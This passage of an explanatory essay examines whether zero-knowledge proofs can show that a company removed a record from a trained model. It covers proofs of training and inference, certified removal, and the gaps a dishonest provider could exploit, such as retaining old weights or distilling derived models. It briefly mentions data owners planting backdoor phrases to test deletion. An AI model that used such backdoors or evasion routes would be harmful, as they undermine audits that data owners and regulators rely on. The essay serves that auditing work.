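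A proof of training supports this premise well, because the circuit trains the model on the same records that it hashes. Other data can still influence the model through its starting weights. If the company fine-tuned a model that had already learned the story in pretraining, removing the story from the fine-tuning data doesn't undo what the model learned earlier.

The unlearning method determines how much of the past the company has to prove. With exact unlearning, the company only has to prove the new run, provided that run starts from public random weights. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts stored changes from the weights, so the company must have proved every round since the first.

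The writer's file also differs from the record in the dataset. Balan and colleagues point out that companies select and transform raw data before training, and that current systems rarely prove these steps. A 5,000-word story is about 6,700 tokens. If the company cuts texts into pieces of 2,048 tokens, the story becomes four records, and the writer cannot compute their hashes without the company's tokenizer and cleaning rules. The company could delete only three of the four records and still give a valid proof for those three.

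Balan and colleagues suggest extending the proofs to start from the raw files. For images, this means decompressing and resizing them inside the circuit. One early system they describe took 306 seconds to prove an edit to a 128-by-128-pixel image, and a later one was about 100 times faster. If the company filters its data with another AI model, it would have to prove that model's decisions too.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, bring in an outside authority, such as a hospital, that signs the datasets it approves. They avoid proving the training steps. Instead, the provider commits to the change $\Delta W$ that fine-tuning made in each layer, derives a vector $v$ from secret numbers tied to the signed dataset, and proves that it computed

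$$B = \langle \Delta W, v \rangle$$

correctly. The angle brackets mean that it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

The provider can compute this value for any change in the weights, although Namazi and colleagues treat it as a link between the model and the dataset. With $v = (3, 5)$, a change of $(2, -1)$ gives 1 and $(0, 4)$ gives 20, and both lead to valid proofs. A provider could fine-tune on the deleted story and attach a signed dataset that doesn't contain it. The signature is still useful evidence of where a dataset came from, but the provider has to prove the training computation to show that the model came from that dataset.

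### Premise 2: the identifier covers every copy

Eisenhofer and colleagues hash each record's identifier together with its contents. If a fan has uploaded the same story under another name, the two copies therefore have unrelated hashes, and deleting one leaves the other on the training list.

A copy of a deleted record can still influence the model after a valid proof of unlearning. For example, a model that predicts the average of its training outputs predicts 6.4 when those outputs are 4, 10, 2, 6 and a second user's copy of the 10. After exact unlearning of the first 10, it predicts 5.5. Without either copy, it would predict 4. The proof for 5.5 is valid, and the result is correct by the definition of exact unlearning, because the second copy belongs to the retained set.

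The company can also create the copy by inventing a user. Eisenhofer and colleagues assume that users authenticate themselves to the company, which prevents outsiders from deleting other people's records, but the company can still make up accounts. They suggest recording every addition in a public transparency log and comparing new records with earlier ones.

For this to work, the log needs a hash of each record's contents without the identifier. If the company mixes a different secret random number into each hash to stop outsiders from guessing the contents, the hashes of two copies no longer match. The company can instead commit to a single secret key, compute every log entry from the key and the contents, and prove that it did so correctly. Identical contents then get identical entries, and outsiders without the key cannot test their guesses.

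Even a perfect log would show only that the same text has come back, which could also happen if an honest user had the same data. Requiring an independent party to certify each new account would make it harder for the company to invent users. But much of a language model's training text comes from web pages, which involve no user accounts.

The comparison also misses near-copies, since changing one comma changes the hash. The company could instead prove that no retained record shares a run of 50 tokens with the story. In a dataset the size of Llama 3.1's, such a run starts at almost every one of the 15.6 trillion tokens. Hashing each run once, at 243 constraints per hash, would take about $3.8 \times 10^{15}$ constraints, some 90 million times as many as in the largest circuit that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested. This check would still miss paraphrases and summaries.

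The writer can make a valid proof stronger evidence that the record is gone by asking the company to search for copies and listing all of them in the request. This works if the writer has a right to every copy, as with a copyrighted story, but not for a fact about a person that many people have written about independently.

### Premise 3: the procedure removes the influence

With exact unlearning, this premise holds by construction. The new model starts from weights the record never influenced and learns only from the retained set, provided the company could not order the data to imitate the old run. If the new model can still summarize the story, it learned to do so from reviews or other copies.

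The story can still have some influence through choices made before training. The company may have picked the learning rate by testing it on data that included the story, or built its tokenizer from text that included it. One story among billions of texts is unlikely to have changed either. The company can rule out this influence by using public data to make these choices, or by including them in the agreed training function and repeating them.

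With approximate unlearning, the premise depends on tests. *ZK-APEX* separates the two claims explicitly: a valid proof certifies that the client applied the agreed operation to the committed weights, while forgetting is not a cryptographic guarantee. Its own criterion for forgetting compares the predictions of the unlearned model $\theta_u$ with those of a retrained model $\theta^*$ on the forget set $D_f$:

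$$\mathcal{A}_f = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x;\theta_u)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x;\theta^*)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different. The method succeeds if $\mathcal{A}_f$ is below an agreed tolerance.

In practice neither party can compute this number, because the retrained model requires both the provider's retained set and the client's private data. *ZK-APEX* therefore uses the retrained model only in experiments, and the proof doesn't involve it.

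An average can also hide a single record's divergence. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a retrained model gives one photo's correct label a probability of 50% while the unlearned model gives it 90%. The divergence for that photo is 0.37, a clear sign that the unlearned model retains information about the photo. If the two models agree on the other 33,599 photos in the forget set, the average divergence is only 0.00001.

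Data owners can test for deletion themselves by planting a backdoor in their data before they hand it over. The writer might put an odd phrase in the story, followed by an equally odd continuation. If the model still completes the phrase that way after the deletion, the story still affects the model. Eisenhofer and colleagues object that such tests are probabilistic and lack a theory of when they work. *ZK-APEX* adds that a dishonest prover can get around them. The company could, for example, filter out the planted continuation.

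A test can show that a model retains information about a record, but a model that passes may still retain some, as the fine-tuning experiments of Siddiqui and colleagues showed. A valid proof makes published tests of a method more relevant because it ensures that the company used the method the researchers tested, but it does not make the method more effective than it was in those tests.

### Joining a proof to certified removal

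The certified removal of Guo and co-authors replaces tests with a mathematical limit. It uses random noise and compares the chances of ending up with a given model. For every set $S$ of possible models, it requires

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S]}{\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S]} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. Someone who sees only the final model therefore learns very little about whether the company ever used the record. A relaxed version allows the limit to fail with a small probability.

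A simplified example shows how noise produces such a limit. After record B is deleted, the best prediction for A, C and D is 4. The company uses a quick update that misses this value by at most 0.001, then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, as it would have done after retraining. This standard deviation is at least ten times the error, so the update and retraining produce nearly the same distribution of results. The probability ratio exceeds about 1.5 in fewer than one case in 10,000.

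The limit assumes that the company ran the algorithm honestly, but a proof of execution could replace this assumption. The company would prove three things:

- The new weights, before the noise, lie within the allowed distance of the optimum on the retained set. The gradient check of Tan and colleagues can prove this.
- The company added noise of the agreed size, from a seed it could neither choose nor predict when it committed to the data. VeriDP already proves the addition of noise without revealing it.
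- The noisy weights have the published hash.

Together these give users a limit on the record's influence and evidence that the limit applies to their case. The combination is also better than a proof of closeness to the optimum alone, because the noise hides any small difference the record made, including anything the company stored in the last digits.

The distance check needs a convex loss. In a language model it could cover only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network, and only if that network had never been trained on the record. More noise gives a stronger limit but makes the model less accurate. The limit also doesn't protect against someone who can compare the new model with a copy of the old one.

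### Premise 4: the committed model is the one in service

If the company keeps answering queries with the old weights, the writer can still extract the story from the service, even if the proof of unlearning is valid.

A proof of inference closes this gap for individual answers. Its statement is

$$y = F(W, x, r), \qquad \mathrm{Com}(W) = C_W$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the random seed for choosing words, $W$ the weights and $C_W$ their commitment. If $C_W$ is the same commitment as in the proof of unlearning, the answer came from the unlearned model.

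Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduced another system the same month. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 401 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random parts of the computation instead of all of it, so that a company can keep its usual floating-point software.

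| | FlashProve (Anthropic) | Sable (Solberg) | FlashProve-Next (Song) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token following a window of text | The whole answer, including random choices and where it stops | A random sample of the computation |
| Time to prove | 111 tokens per second on one H100 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds |
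| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, security proof unfinished |

According to Solberg, Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and the proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same text. For a service with 10 million such requests a day, proving every answer with Sable would cost $640,000 a day and occupy about 10,700 graphics processors around the clock.

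The company doesn't have to prove every answer. Balan and colleagues describe a strategy called "predict, then prove", in which users get answers immediately and proofs later. The company could sign each answer together with the commitment, and an auditor could then demand proofs for a random sample. 1,000 proofs a day would cost $64 and would almost certainly expose a company that used the old model for 1% of its answers. To catch a company that uses the old model only for questions about the story, the auditor has to ask such questions and disguise them as ordinary requests.

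This kind of audit is more limited when the weights are secret. Solberg estimates that proofs like Sable's would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, or 20 days at this rate. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. By default, FlashProve also checks only one token, which is too little to show that a whole passage came from the committed model. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard.

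Sampling parts of the computation is riskier for unlearning than for the frauds Song has in mind, such as substituting a cheaper model. At the default settings, a proof can still pass when just under half of the computation is wrong. An old model and its unlearned successor may differ in only one matrix per layer, as after fine-tuning with VeriLoRA. A company that swapped the old matrices back in might stay below the 50% threshold, although Song's system also counts as wrong some of the computation that depends on a wrong part. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work by a factor of 6.6.

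*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work much further by revealing only the values along individual paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a complete proof with zkLLM. Checking so few values is more likely to detect a very different model than one with a few altered weights.

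The proofs of unlearning and inference must also refer to the same weights. Balan and colleagues note that the two proofs often use different proof systems that are not directly compatible, for instance because they round numbers differently. ZkAudit links the two proofs directly. Otherwise, the company would need an extra proof that both commitments contain the same model, and Balan and colleagues are unsure whether this would be efficient.

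Rounding can undo the unlearning. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, and the company then rounds all weights to multiples of 0.25 to save memory. Both values round to 0.5. If this happens throughout the model, the company can give valid proofs of the unlearning, the rounding and every answer while using the same rounded weights it would have used without unlearning. The agreed procedure therefore has to include the rounding, and tests of forgetting have to use the rounded model.

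A proof of inference also doesn't stop the company from putting the story in the prompt. If the service searches a collection of documents before it answers, and the story is still in that collection, the unlearned model can quote it word for word. The writer would have to ask the company to remove the story from the collection too.

### Premise 5: old copies are gone or unused

No proof about a computation can show that a company has erased a file. If two companies run the protocol with the same inputs and random numbers, they publish the same hashes and proofs, even if one of them first copied its weights to a drive and kept the copy. A verifier who accepts one company's proof therefore has to accept the other's. Even the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would fit on an ordinary drive.

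Erasure is easier to check on a small device with a known amount of memory and no way to send data elsewhere. The verifier can send enough random data to fill the memory and ask for it back. A device that returns all of it has no room left for the old contents. This test does not work for a data centre, which can add storage and send data elsewhere. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite research on secure erasure for small devices but call secure erasure a non-trivial problem in itself. They add that with a proof of erasure, users would not need to check every later update, since a company cannot train again on a record it no longer has.

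*ZK-APEX* offers what it calls verifiable use rather than erasure, in which every later answer or update must refer to the commitment to the new weights. The client may still store the old model, but it cannot produce a valid proof for an answer from that model. This may be enough for a writer who mainly wants the public service to stop reproducing the story.

Verifiable use helps only where someone demands proofs. The company could still use the old model internally or sell it, and a thief could publish it. If the weights were available for download, other people have copies that no agreement with the company covers.

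Derived models are harder to trace than copies. Suppose the average-predicting model gives 5.5 before B is deleted, and the company trains a smaller model to imitate it. After the deletion, the main model predicts 4, but the small one still predicts 5.5. The small model was trained only on the main model's predictions, so the company could truthfully prove that it never trained the small model on B.

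To cover such cases, each commitment would have to list the models that supplied its starting weights or training data. Deleting a record from one model would then require updating every model derived from it. C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of media files, already links files to their source material in this way. Balan and colleagues propose linking the commitments from each stage of an AI pipeline, which could connect models in the same way. A company could still leave a model out of the records, and users would notice only if they demanded proofs from the service that runs it.

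### What regulators have ordered

Regulators can order changes to models. The FTC required Everalbum to delete its face recognition models as well as the photos, and a proof of unlearning could not have shown that the company complied, because erasure falls under the fifth premise. Balan and colleagues cite a European Data Protection Board opinion under which authorities may order a company to retrain a model after unlawful processing of personal data. A proof of exact unlearning fits such an order better, since it shows the retraining took place.

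Balan and colleagues would like regulators to check the proofs. The circuit reveals a model's architecture and training procedure, which companies often want to keep secret, so a regulator could verify the proofs in private and issue a certificate. The regulator would first have to decide which unlearning procedures count as deletion. It would also need technical standards, but Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs.

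They describe this as a possible future role for regulators. Their paper, published in June 2025, doesn't name any data-protection authority or court that has asked for or accepted a proof of unlearning. It is unclear whether any has.
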